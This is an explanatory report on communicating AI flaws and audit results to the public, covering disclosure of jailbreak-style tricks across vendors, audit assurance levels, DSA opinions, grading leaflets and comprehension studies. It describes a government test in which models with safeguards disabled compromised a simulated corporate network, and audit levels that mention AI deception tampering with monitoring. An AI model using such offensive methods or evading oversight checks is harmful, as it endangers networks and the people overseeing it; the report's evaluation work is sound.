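One flaw can affect many ordinary software products too, usually because they share a component. The component's maintainers write one fix and everyone else installs it. CISA also recommends a "software bill of materials", a list of a product's components, so that a company can check whether it uses the faulty one.

The same trick may fool five companies' chatbots even if they share no component that causes the flaw. Each company then has to find its own fix, and the trick may succeed 3% of the time on one model and 40% on another. If a researcher agrees on a publication date with only one company, publishing could expose the other four companies' customers. Several researchers who had found flaws of this kind asked Longpre and colleagues where to report them, and the answer was often to fill in several different forms.

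Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors. A developer gains little by helping a rival, but without sharing, the slowest company may never hear about the problem. An independent coordinator could tell all of them and set one disclosure date. CERT, a center at Carnegie Mellon University, already does this for software that several companies use. The public record could then have one number for the trick and a separate fix status for each model.

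### Agreeing on what is a flaw

A bank's rules determine whether a customer may see a stranger's balance, but no similar rule settles whether a chatbot's joke about a politician is harmful. Microsoft's researchers had the same difficulty with the political requests in an earlier red-team study.

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behavior that allow a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Building on a proposal they made in 2025, they accept reports of any flaw, even if no attacker is involved and nobody has been harmed. They chose this breadth because a narrow form excludes problems that nobody anticipated. But an "implicit" policy is unwritten, so reasonable people can disagree about whether a model has violated it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that others may dispute their categories.

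Companies often exclude disputed cases from their vulnerability programs. Google, for example, has defined four categories of prompt attacks, and only three qualify for its program. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that disclosure policies concentrate on technical problems, although real AI incidents mostly concern harmful content. A developer doesn't have to accept every complaint as a flaw, but it could publish the rule it applied and the number of reports it rejected under that rule, so that outsiders could at least see what it excludes.

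### The guidelines, the code and the standard

Governments have already applied secure by design to AI, mainly for security. In November 2023, CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for developing secure AI systems, with the support of 23 cybersecurity organizations. CISA says the guidelines apply to all AI systems and follow the same three principles as its advice for ordinary software.

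In January 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned this work into a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which is an addendum to the government's code for ordinary software. Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier* lists vulnerability disclosure policies among its measures. ETSI, a European standards body, then used the code and the guidelines to develop a standard, which it adopted on December 8, 2025. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. The UK government had already promised to update its code to match (DSIT, 2025).

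ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles that cover a system from design to disposal. They include documenting data, models and prompts, testing the system, and communicating with users and other affected people. A buyer can require the standard in a contract, which is simpler than writing its own list of requirements. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it. ETSI directs it "solely to professionals" with suitable experience, so it is not suitable for a bank customer.

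Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required software manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. OpenSSF's *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers* (2026) explains the deadline to open-source developers. The requirement would not cover a chatbot that gives biased answers without an attacker's involvement.

### Why flaw counts mislead

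A catalog makes it easy to count flaws, and newspapers usually report the count first. In November 2026 the technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. Reading one record a minute, forty hours a week, would take about 42 weeks.

The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, which has become very good at finding flaws. Zabierek and Lord point out that the flaws have been in the software for years and belong to types that were already common 20 years ago. The increase doesn't mean that software became twice as dangerous. Finding an old flaw raises the public total but gives the maker a chance to fix it.

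Clubic also reported that attackers exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that had hardly changed. But because the total had more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws had roughly doubled too, from under 700 to about 1,400 (1.4% of 100,000). This comparison is uncertain, because some attacks go unnoticed and criminals have had less time to use the newest flaws.

CISA has responded to the large number of new flaws by trying to help companies decide what to fix first. In September it stopped publishing its weekly roundups of them, according to *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026). For most readers, a short list of flaws that attackers are already using is far more helpful than a list of every new flaw.

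Counts of fixes also need care. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. This low fix rate, about 4%, is hard to interpret because maintainers are often volunteers, some reports may have been recent or duplicates, and a maintainer might fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. The count of fixes also doesn't show how many users are protected, since a fix protects only the people who install it.

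Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies, shows why the unit of counting matters. *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (SC Media, 2026) reports that by June Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and developed over 2,000 patches. Readers can't infer from these figures that nine out of ten flaws remained open, because the findings can include duplicates, which Athena works to remove, and a single patch can fix several flaws.

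CISA warns against treating a high CVE count as a bad sign, because a company that looks harder will find more. The same would be true of a public catalog of AI flaws. Suppose one developer tests thoroughly, publishes 40 flaws and fixes 38, while another barely tests, publishes four and fixes one. The second has a shorter list but more known flaws still open, and probably many more that it hasn't found. A reader needs to know how much testing each did, how serious the flaws were and how long they stayed open, because the count alone makes the developer that tested less look better.

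### Bias and ordinary errors

The strongest objection to using security practice for AI reporting is that security practice is about attackers. CISA defines secure by design as reasonable protection against "malicious cyber actors", and ETSI treats AI security as part of cybersecurity. But the warehouse software can mark down applicants over fifty, and the dosing tool can recommend ten times the right amount, without anyone attacking them.

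The warehouse software hasn't leaked any data, altered any or made any unavailable, so its CVSS values for *C*, *I* and *A* would all be zero, and so would the impact. Under CVSS, a flaw with no impact scores 0 out of 10, even if it denied thousands of people a chance at a job. A developer that ranked its repairs by this score would fix the bias last.

The objection holds for the standards and the severity score, but it is weaker against the rest of the system. A contact address, an identifying number, a root cause and a fix status are as useful for bias as for a data leak. Longpre and colleagues' form accepts reports of both, and its question about bad intentions only determines which questions come next. The severity score would need a replacement based on how many people the flaw affects, how badly, and whether they can undo the harm.

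Safe harbor may be more important for bias research than for security research. A single screenshot can prove that the chatbot revealed a balance, but showing that software gives older applicants lower scores takes hundreds of comparable applications. A researcher might have to invent the applicants, which could violate the vendor's terms of use. A safe harbor policy that covers only security research would not protect this researcher.

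Coordinated disclosure, though, shouldn't carry over unchanged. Keeping the account-number flaw secret for 90 days protects customers from criminals who don't know about it yet, but the same delay for the bias would protect only the vendor and its clients while older applicants go on losing interviews. The vendor deserves a chance to check the finding and correct mistakes, but a week or two may be enough. Hospitals need a warning about the dosing tool's error the same day, because a nurse who knows about it can watch for it.

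A fix also doesn't undo earlier harm. Once the banks install the missing check, nobody else can use the flaw to see a stranger's balance. An update to the warehouse software would help the next applicant over fifty but do nothing for those the software had already marked down. The employer would need to tell them what happened and review their applications again, and the software industry's reporting system has no step for that.

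## Turning a technical finding into a summary, label or grade

Few job applicants or patients will read a 200-page system card or search a catalog of software flaws. If an audit's findings reach them at all, they usually arrive as a paragraph, a label or a letter grade. Whoever writes the short version has to choose what to leave out, and a bad choice can mislead readers even when the audit was good.

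### The main formats

Suppose an auditor has written a 120-page report on the software that ranks warehouse applicants. There are several ways to shorten it.

| Format | How someone produces it from the report | What an applicant might see |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language summary | A writer restates the main findings without technical terms | "The software gave people over fifty lower scores than younger people with similar experience" |
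| Label or leaflet | Selected results go into a layout that is the same for every product | Fairness: C. Reliability: B. Tested in May |
| Letter grade | A formula combines the scores from many checks | C |
| Auditor's opinion | The auditor compares the evidence with set criteria and picks one of a few verdicts | "Negative" |
| Layered report | The publisher puts a summary first and links it to the methods and data | One paragraph, with the results by age one click away |
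| Public register | A government or other body collects the records in one place | The software's entry, next to its competitors' |

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, argue that an audit should end in a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that people can act on it. An open-ended list of risks leaves readers to work out how worried to be. But they want the criteria to be public, because readers can't interpret a pass without knowing what the auditor checked. Several of the researchers work for BABL AI, a company that has carried out audits under New York's hiring law.

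### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a full report for audits of leading AI developers. It would describe the audit's scope, including anything the auditor excluded and why. It would also give the assurance level, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, recommendations, and as much documentation as the auditor can safely include. The company's board would get the full report, while the public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions.

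They define four levels. The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Work behind the conclusion | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months, mostly testing one system from outside | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company conceals | $300,000–$600,000 |
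| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents and staff interviews | The auditor repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years of access to all systems and decisions | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
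| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of the hardware | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

The level describes the auditor's confidence, but a non-specialist could easily mistake it for a safety rating. A level 3 audit could conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. The level and the conclusion therefore have to be reported together. "Level 1: no evidence of dangerous hacking ability" is weak reassurance, because at that level the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. Without "Level 1", the same conclusion sounds as if the auditor has shown that the system is harmless.

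### Three opinions on Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits cover many legal duties, including some about the algorithms that choose what users see. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the law's list of what each report must contain. Each report must include a summary of the main findings, one of three possible opinions and, unless the opinion is fully positive, recommendations with a timetable.

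The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the rules for these audits. A "positive" conclusion on a duty means the auditor is reasonably sure that the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means the same, but the auditor also suggests improvements or remarks on the benchmarks the platform used. "Negative" means the auditor is reasonably sure that the platform did not comply. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

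This rule makes the overall opinion almost useless for comparing platforms. A parent comparing TikTok with Instagram, for example, would find that both received a negative opinion. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, 19 of the 21 platforms that published audits in the second round, in late 2025, received a negative overall opinion. Yet 79% of the opinions on individual duties were positive, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative. A platform with 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently would have a 95% chance of failing at least one.

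The only fully positive opinion went to Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site. It meant that the auditor concluded the site had met the duties covered by the audit, not that the auditor recommended the site.

KPMG, a large accounting and consulting firm, found that some first-round auditors gave a fourth outcome, a "disclaimer of opinion", which means they declined to reach a conclusion. Readers need to know that a disclaimer is neither a pass nor a fail. KPMG (2026) reports that investigations by the European Commission continued to limit the overall conclusions in the second round.

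Platforms don't always present audit opinions in the same way. The audit report that Google (2025) published for its app store has a summary grid in which "in compliance" covers both kinds of positive opinion and "partial compliance" covers some negative ones. The grid also distinguishes problems that Google has dealt with from those still open, which the three official opinions don't do. But someone who compares Google's "partial compliance" with another platform's "negative" may think Google did better, even though the auditors reached the same verdict.

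The full reports are no easier to compare. Each platform publishes its own, and DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found large differences in how the reports on eight platforms documented the duty to let influencers label paid posts. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the 19 reports from the first round. Zornetta knew of no earlier academic analysis, although the reports had been public for more than a year and a half. Ordinary users are even less likely than researchers to have read them.

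### The UK's two-tier record

Under the UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use in two-tier records on the government's website. The first tier is a short account for the general public of what the tool does and why the body uses it, with a contact address. The second tier covers who is responsible for the tool, how it affects decisions, what data it uses, and the risks and safeguards.

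The government introduced the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, but public bodies had published only 33 records by January 2025. Each body writes its own record, and no outside auditor gives an opinion on the tool. If a department flags someone's benefit claim for investigation, that person might learn from the record that an algorithm was involved, but would have to rely on the department's own assurance that it worked properly.

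Many people will read only the top layer of a layered report. In *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like*, TAIRC recommends that the opening give the question, the main finding, its most important limitation, and the decisions that the evidence can't support. Where nobody ran a test, it should say "not evaluated", because readers may otherwise assume that the system passed.

### How a leaflet turns scores into grades

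The auditing company Eticas has published detailed rules for converting audit results into letter grades. Its *AI Audit Leaflet*, a working draft from March 2026, is inspired by nutrition labels and the leaflets in medicine packets. It covers fairness, reliability, privacy, security and governance.

The auditor first scores every check from 0 (little or no problem) to 5 (a severe problem). Some scores come from measurements, such as how often a chatbot's answers are accurate. Others come from counting evidence, such as the share of required documents that exist, or from the auditor's judgment, such as whether a plan for handling incidents is good enough. A measurement well above a set threshold scores 0 or 1, one near it scores 2 or 3, and one well below it scores 4 or 5. The draft doesn't specify how close a result must be to count as near.

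The auditor then goes through five rules in order, and the first one that fits decides the grade.

| Order | Scores | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least one 5, and at least half the checks score 3 or more | E, systemic failure |
| 2 | At least one 5, or at least half the checks score 4 or more | D, critical issues |
| 3 | At least one 4, or at least half the checks score 3 or more | C, moderate issues |
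| 4 | Nothing above 2, and fewer than half the checks score 2 | A, no significant issues |
| 5 | Anything else | B, minor issues |

These rules are better than a simple average because a company can't make up for a critical failure by doing well on everything else. If one check scores 5 and nine score 0, the average is only 0.5, but the grade is still D.

The grade still depends heavily on which checks the auditor includes, because each one counts equally. Suppose the warehouse software scores 3, 3, 0 and 0 on four fairness checks. Half the scores are 3 or more, so it gets a C. If the auditor adds a fifth check that almost any product would pass, the scores become 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, and the grade rises to B although the software hasn't changed. A reader who sees only the letter can't notice this. The same letter can also cover very different products, since scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 and scores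 of 4, 3, 3 and 3 both earn a C.

For software that makes decisions about people, Eticas separately grades the training data, the model's evaluation and its performance in real use. It averages the three grades and rounds any fraction toward the worse grade. In Eticas' mock-up of a leaflet, an imaginary system gets B, C and D for fairness. Counting A as 1 and E as 5, these average 3, which is a C. Eticas also limits the overall grade to C or worse if a system gets a D or E at any stage.

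That rule is too weak. A system graded A, A and E averages 2.33, which rounds up to 3, so software with a "systemic failure" in real use could get an overall grade meaning "moderate issues". Job applicants encounter the software only in real use, and clean training data won't help them. The leaflet also prints the three separate grades, but a vendor could quote only the overall one. Eticas could fix this by never letting the overall grade be better than the grade for real use.

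The same mock-up gives the system a B for security but includes a note that nobody has yet tested how well it resists attacks. It is only a design preview, but it shows how a missing test can look like a fairly good result.

Eticas also describes a December 2025 audit of Career Scoops, a chatbot that gives schoolchildren career advice. The auditors found that its tone was about equally positive for different groups of students, but they did not check whether it recommended different careers to them. A chatbot could recommend nursing to girls and engineering to boys in the same cheerful tone, so a good fairness grade based on this audit would not have shown parents whether the chatbot had the bias they were most likely to care about. Eticas proposes testing for this bias with pairs of student profiles that differ only in gender or race.

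### One finding in three formats

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had taken over the hardest simulated company network it had ever built. In the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute explains that it had not planted a way into the network, which it calls Zero Energy, and that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. An accurate headline about the newer model could be:

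> **AI hacks simulated company in 12 out of 12 tests, with safeguards off and no defenders**

A short fact box has room for the third important condition and some practical details:

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in all 12 attempts without human help. A typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. The testers used a pre-release version and turned off its safeguards against hacking, and no security team was defending the network. A setup error also gave the model more access at the start than the testers intended. It is still unknown whether the public version could do this, or whether a security team would have stopped it.

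A technical entry would include far more. The details here come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra, cyber safeguards disabled |
| Goal | Recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's built-in Administrator account |
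| Starting point | A Kali Linux virtual machine with access to the network but no domain credentials or internet connection |
| Setup error | A router misconfiguration let the model fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services directly |
| Successes | 12 of 12 runs; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |
| Median run | 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens, $168 |
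| Fastest run | 5 hours 18 minutes, about $50 |
| Defenses | Automated endpoint protection, but no human or AI response team; Windows virtualization-based security off; no patches from September 2026 or later |
| Network | Small and entirely on the company's premises, with no cloud identity services or real users |

Even this entry needs interpretation, because 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%. The same reasoning limits what 100 failed attacks can prove.

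### What happens without the conditions

Real headlines left out most of these conditions. The Next Web's headline was *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), but the typical run took about three times as long. The page's one-line description included "with safeguards off", so that condition can fit in a very short text. SecurityWeek's headline, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026), included no conditions either.

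Benchmark.pl's headline *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) translates as "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it." The test did not involve the ChatGPT that the public uses, and the network was imaginary. Thesis9 also points out that the five hours were spent passing a test and the five months building it, so comparing them does not compare human and AI hackers.

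If a summary leaves out "safeguards off", readers may think that anyone with a ChatGPT account can do this. If it leaves out "no defenders", they may think that the model can evade a security team, which the institute didn't test. If it leaves out the setup error, they may think the model broke in from outside, when it effectively began with a foothold in the network. The institute plans to test those two starting points separately in the next version.

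Someone who reads only the conditions could make the opposite mistake and dismiss the result. The institute calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger budget, better tools or human guidance might improve the model's performance. Attackers may also find a way around the safeguards. If a headline has room for only one condition, the choice should depend on who will read it. The public most needs to see "safeguards off", while a hospital's security manager, who has to plan for attackers using models without safeguards, most needs to see "no defenders".

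Rankings can also mislead when they leave out the test conditions. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which only Claude Mythos finished breaking into a network. A cheap harness, software that helps a model carry out a task, then closed the gap. The ranking may have been accurate for the original setup, but a buyer who saw only the list would have greatly overestimated the difference between the models.

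### Pass marks, seals and old results

Any grade with a known threshold gives companies a reason to aim just above it. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, people improve the measure instead of what it was meant to represent. If an impact ratio of 0.8 earns a pass, a vendor can adjust its software until it reaches 0.81 and stop there. A company can also look for a more lenient auditor. The social media platform X replaced FTI Consulting after the firm gave relatively critical opinions in its DSA audit, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). This doesn't prove X wanted a softer audit, but a reader who sees only this year's opinion won't know that the auditor has changed.

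A seal gives readers even less information than a grade and, like New York's all-green dashboards, is easy to mistake for a guarantee. The warehouse vendor could put "independently audited" on its website after an audit that covered only security, not age. A vendor that uses a seal should at least have to print the audit's subject, date and assurance level beside it.

Even a good summary goes out of date. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) explain that evidence of a system's reliability applies to the conditions tested. An image classifier that works on grainy pictures may still fail in fog. They add that changes to the model, its data or its surroundings can make the evidence outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a leading AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to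 lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and propose a public tracker that shows each company's current auditor and latest conclusions.

The AI Security Institute's finding was already partly out of date when it was published, because OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version the institute tested. A fact box naming the tested version lets readers check this, but screenshots of the headline will keep circulating without the box.

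### Files that a screen reader can't use

The format of a published result can prevent some people from reading it. Blind people often use screen readers, which turn a document's text into speech or braille. A screen reader can't extract the numbers from a chart that exists only as an image. If a table's headings aren't properly linked to its cells, the listener will hear a series of numbers with no way to tell what they refer to.

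Google's DSA report may have this problem. The text that software extracts from its summary grid includes the legal article numbers but not the result for each one. A listener might hear "16.4, 20.4, 34.2" without learning which duties Google had met. Labels that rely on red and green are similarly hard for color-blind people to read, whereas a letter grade doesn't depend on color.

Fixing these problems costs little compared with an audit. TAIRC recommends publishing reports as ordinary web pages, with the numbers behind every chart given in text and PDFs offered only as extra copies. UK government guidance also treats new PDFs as a last resort. TAIRC advises publishers to test a report by giving people tasks, such as asking a screen-reader user to find the system's worst result, because automated checks don't measure whether readers understand the page.

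A US Justice Department rule requires state and local governments to make their websites meet a common accessibility standard, by April 2027 if they have at least 50,000 residents and by April 2028 if they have fewer. The rule would cover a city's register of hiring audits, but not the system cards that private developers publish.

### Whether a rough summary is better than nothing

People who defend labels and grades can accept most of these criticisms and reply that having none would be worse. Almost nobody will read the 120-page report on the warehouse software, so without a grade most applicants will know nothing about it. Imperfect formats can also improve once people start using them. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* called the first DSA audits a step forward for accountability and transparency, and they did make new information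 about the platforms public. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), though critical, found useful disclosures in them, such as the benchmarks that platforms had set for their own compliance.

This is a strong argument for publishing something short, but it doesn't justify leaving out the conditions. Even a short summary has room for "safeguards off", a version number and a date. A misleading grade is also not always better than no grade. An applicant who knows nothing about the software might ask for a person to review a rejection, while one who has seen a B for fairness might not.

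A fixed format doesn't guarantee useful content. TAIRC cites a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, which found that the evaluation and limitations sections were among those developers filled in least often. A regulator that creates a label should therefore decide what happens when a developer leaves a field blank. One option is to withhold the grade until the developer supplies the missing result.

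Grades are most useful when someone is choosing between similar products that the same auditor has tested in the same way. A school comparing ten career chatbots could use the grades to rule out the worst five, then read the full results for the rest. A student who wants to know whether the chosen chatbot treats girls differently needs a sentence giving that result and the number of profiles the auditor tried.

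## What non-specialists understand when they read test results

An accurate summary can still mislead readers who misunderstand it or trust it too much. Researchers have looked for these problems by showing people fairness rules, error tables, cards and certification labels. But their studies measured different things, and a format can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Four ways to measure success

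A one-page summary might explain that software that ranks warehouse applicants gives lower scores to people over fifty. A researcher could test the page on applicants in at least four ways.

| Outcome | What the researcher might ask |
|---|---|
| Liking | Was this page easy to read? |
| Trust | Do you trust the software? |
| Understanding | Which age group got lower scores? |
| Deciding | Would you ask for a person to review your application? |

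A rise in trust is good only if the software deserves it. The software here doesn't deserve it, so a page that made older applicants trust it more would have failed, even if they liked reading the page. Decisions matter most to applicants but are the hardest to study, because the researcher has to know which choice is better for each person.

### Do people understand fairness rules?

Job seekers in New York who manage to find an audit get a table of impact ratios, often with little explanation. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, tested how well non-experts understand demographic parity, the idea behind the ratio. This rule requires an employer to make offers to the same share of male and female applicants, which would give both groups an impact ratio of 1.

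The researchers described a manager who had to follow this rule and asked 147 US adults nine questions about the rule. One was whether it always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. The correct answer is no, because if half the applicants are men but the ten most qualified are all women, a manager with ten offers still has to give five to men.

People got 6.2 of the nine questions right on average, but seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of those right. Of the 146 people who said how they had answered, 57 had relied at least partly on their own ideas of fairness instead of the rule. They averaged fewer than five correct answers, compared with about seven for those who used only the rule. Someone who reads that a hiring tool is "fair" could easily rely on their own idea of fairness too.

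In a second study, 349 people each got one of four rules, this time with pictures:

- men and women get offers at the same rate (demographic parity)
- qualified men and qualified women miss out on offers at the same rate
- unqualified men and unqualified women get offers at the same rate
- both of the previous two rules hold (equalized odds)

On average, people answered 53% of the questions correctly. They did worst on the rule about qualified people who are rejected, scoring about 11 percentage points lower than on demographic parity. Several wrote that they didn't see why an employer would turn down a qualified applicant.

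The comparison between rules is shaky, though, because the researchers dropped questions that turned out to measure understanding poorly, and they dropped different ones for each rule. The score for the hardest rule is based on only four questions, compared with seven or eight for the others. The effect of education is more convincing. People with a bachelor's degree scored about 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school, after allowing for which rule they saw. The sample was better educated than the US population, so a typical group of adults might do worse.

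Testing people's understanding is more reliable than asking them whether they understood. In the first study, confident people scored higher, but in the second, Saha and colleagues found no relationship between confidence and score. Approval may also be misleading. In the first study, people who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 correct answers, while people who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The second study found a much weaker link in the same direction. If a company's survey finds that readers approve of its fairness measure, that approval may come mostly from the people who understood the measure least.

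### The four numbers in an error table

Technical reports often show a system's errors in a table called a confusion matrix. Imagine a hospital's software checks 1,000 patients for signs that they will become seriously ill, and 20 of them do.

| | Became seriously ill | Stayed well |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 (true positives) | 98 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 4 (false negatives) | 882 (true negatives) |

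"Positive" means that the software flagged the patient, and "true" means that it was right. The software was right about 898 of 1,000 patients (16 true positives and 882 true negatives), so the vendor can advertise 90% accuracy. Software that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate but useless, because it would miss every patient with the condition.

The 98 false alarms are 10% of the patients who stayed well but 86% of the patients the software flagged. A healthy person who wants to know the risk of a false alarm needs the first figure, while a flagged patient needs the second, which is the chance that the alarm is false.

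In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) first interviewed seven people and surveyed 102 more to find out what confuses people about these tables. All seven interviewees and 98% of the survey participants had trouble with the terms. One interviewee pointed out that a "positive" result from a doctor suggests that something is wrong, and couldn't tell what "positive" meant for a defendant.

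The researchers then ran an experiment with 483 US adults who had never come across a confusion matrix. Each person saw COMPAS results for two groups of defendants in one of five formats and answered 11 questions. One format was the standard table, and another replaced the table's "positive" and "negative" with plainer terms such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended". The other three used the plain terms in a diagram or chart.

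| Format | Correct answers out of 11 | "Easy to understand", from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard table | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Table with plain terms | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Tree diagram | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Bar chart | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Flow chart | 8.9 | 4.8 |

Plain terms helped people a lot, mainly with finding numbers in the table and applying them to a new defendant. They take almost no effort to use, so there is little excuse for publishing the standard table to a general audience. On questions that asked people to compare groups or work out percentages, however, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Some of these questions involved the difference between the share of non-reoffenders labeled high-risk and the share of people labeled high-risk who did not reoffend, which was at the center of the COMPAS argument.

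The flow chart helped with those questions and was the only one of the three diagrams that clearly worked better than the plain table overall. But people didn't find it any easier, which Shen and colleagues think is most likely because they weren't used to it. A publisher who tested the formats by asking readers which one they preferred could easily reject the one they understood best.

The participants probably tried harder than ordinary readers would, because they could earn up to $2 extra for correct answers. They also didn't have to decide anything about a defendant, so the experiment shows that people can read a better table but didn't test whether they make better judgments with it.

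### Counting people instead of combining percentages

The hospital could describe the same software to patients in either of these ways:

> Two percent of patients become seriously ill. The software flags 80% of those patients and 10% of the others.

> Of 1,000 patients, 20 become seriously ill, and the software flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 who stay well.

A flagged patient wants to know the chance of becoming ill. Many people who read the first version would answer 80%, which is the share of ill patients the software flags. The correct calculation is

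0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 14%.

With the second version, a reader only has to add 16 and 98 to see that 16 of the 114 flagged patients become ill. That is still 14%, but the counts already reflect how few patients become ill, so the reader doesn't have to remember that or multiply percentages.

Psychologists call the counts in the second version natural frequencies. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have studied them since the 1990s, mostly with medical tests. In one exercise, they asked 160 gynecologists how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer. Only 21% picked the best of four answers. After a short training session on turning the percentages into natural frequencies, 87% did. The gynecologists were specialists, so their poor first result suggests that the format is as much of a problem as the reader's lack of expertise.

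Without training, the improvement is usually smaller. In 2017, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of 35 articles and estimated that about 4% of people solve such problems when given percentages and about 24% when given natural frequencies. Even with natural frequencies, then, about three-quarters of people get the answer wrong. A report for patients should therefore print the answer itself, "of every 114 patients the software flags, 16 become seriously ill".

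This is a bigger change than replacing "30%" with "3 out of 10". Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, cite evidence that the smaller change also helps people who struggle with numbers. But a flagged patient who reads "the software flags 8 out of 10 ill patients" still doesn't know how many healthy people it flags.

### The drug facts box

The best evidence that a short table can improve decisions comes from medicine. Two American doctors, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, designed a one-page "drug facts box" for prescription drugs. It lists what a drug is for and has two columns, one for people who took the drug and one for people who took a placebo or another treatment. The columns show how many people in each group got better and how many had each side effect.

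They and their colleague Gilbert Welch tested the box in two randomized trials, published in 2009. In both, half the participants got real drug advertisements with the usual page of fine print, and the other half got the ads with a drug facts box in place of the fine print.

In the first trial, 231 participants read about two heartburn drugs, one much more effective than the other. In the group with the box, 70% knew this, compared with 8% of the group with the fine print. When asked which drug they would take for bad heartburn if both were free, 68% of the people with the box chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those without it. In the second trial, with 219 participants, 72% of the people with the box correctly stated how much a cholesterol drug reduced their risk, compared with 9% of the others. Many of the others thought the benefit was at least ten times as large as it was.

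These trials measured both understanding and a choice with a fairly clear right answer, which AI studies rarely do. The choice was hypothetical, so people with real heartburn might have acted differently. Still, a rise from 31% to 68% is very large for a change to one page of an advertisement.

An AI developer could quickly copy the box's layout, but getting the numbers would be much harder. Drug companies already have the numbers for the second column because they must run trials with a comparison group before they can sell a drug. For the hospital's software, that column would show how many seriously ill patients doctors and nurses catch without it, and how many healthy patients they needlessly alarm. For hiring software, it would show the figures for human recruiters, which New York's audits lack.

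### Short cards and long reports

Model cards were meant to serve a broad readership, but all the experts who discussed them for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) thought that an analyst without special training wouldn't understand a card or know how to act on it. They also found the standard card too wordy to skim. Their criticism is useful, but experts can overestimate or underestimate what other people understand.

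Bogucka and colleagues report that non-experts in a study by Bracamonte and colleagues rated longer versions of a model card as harder to understand than a short one, but the short one made them trust the AI slightly less. That lower trust might be a drawback or an advantage, depending on how good the AI was. The ratings also don't show which version people actually understood better.

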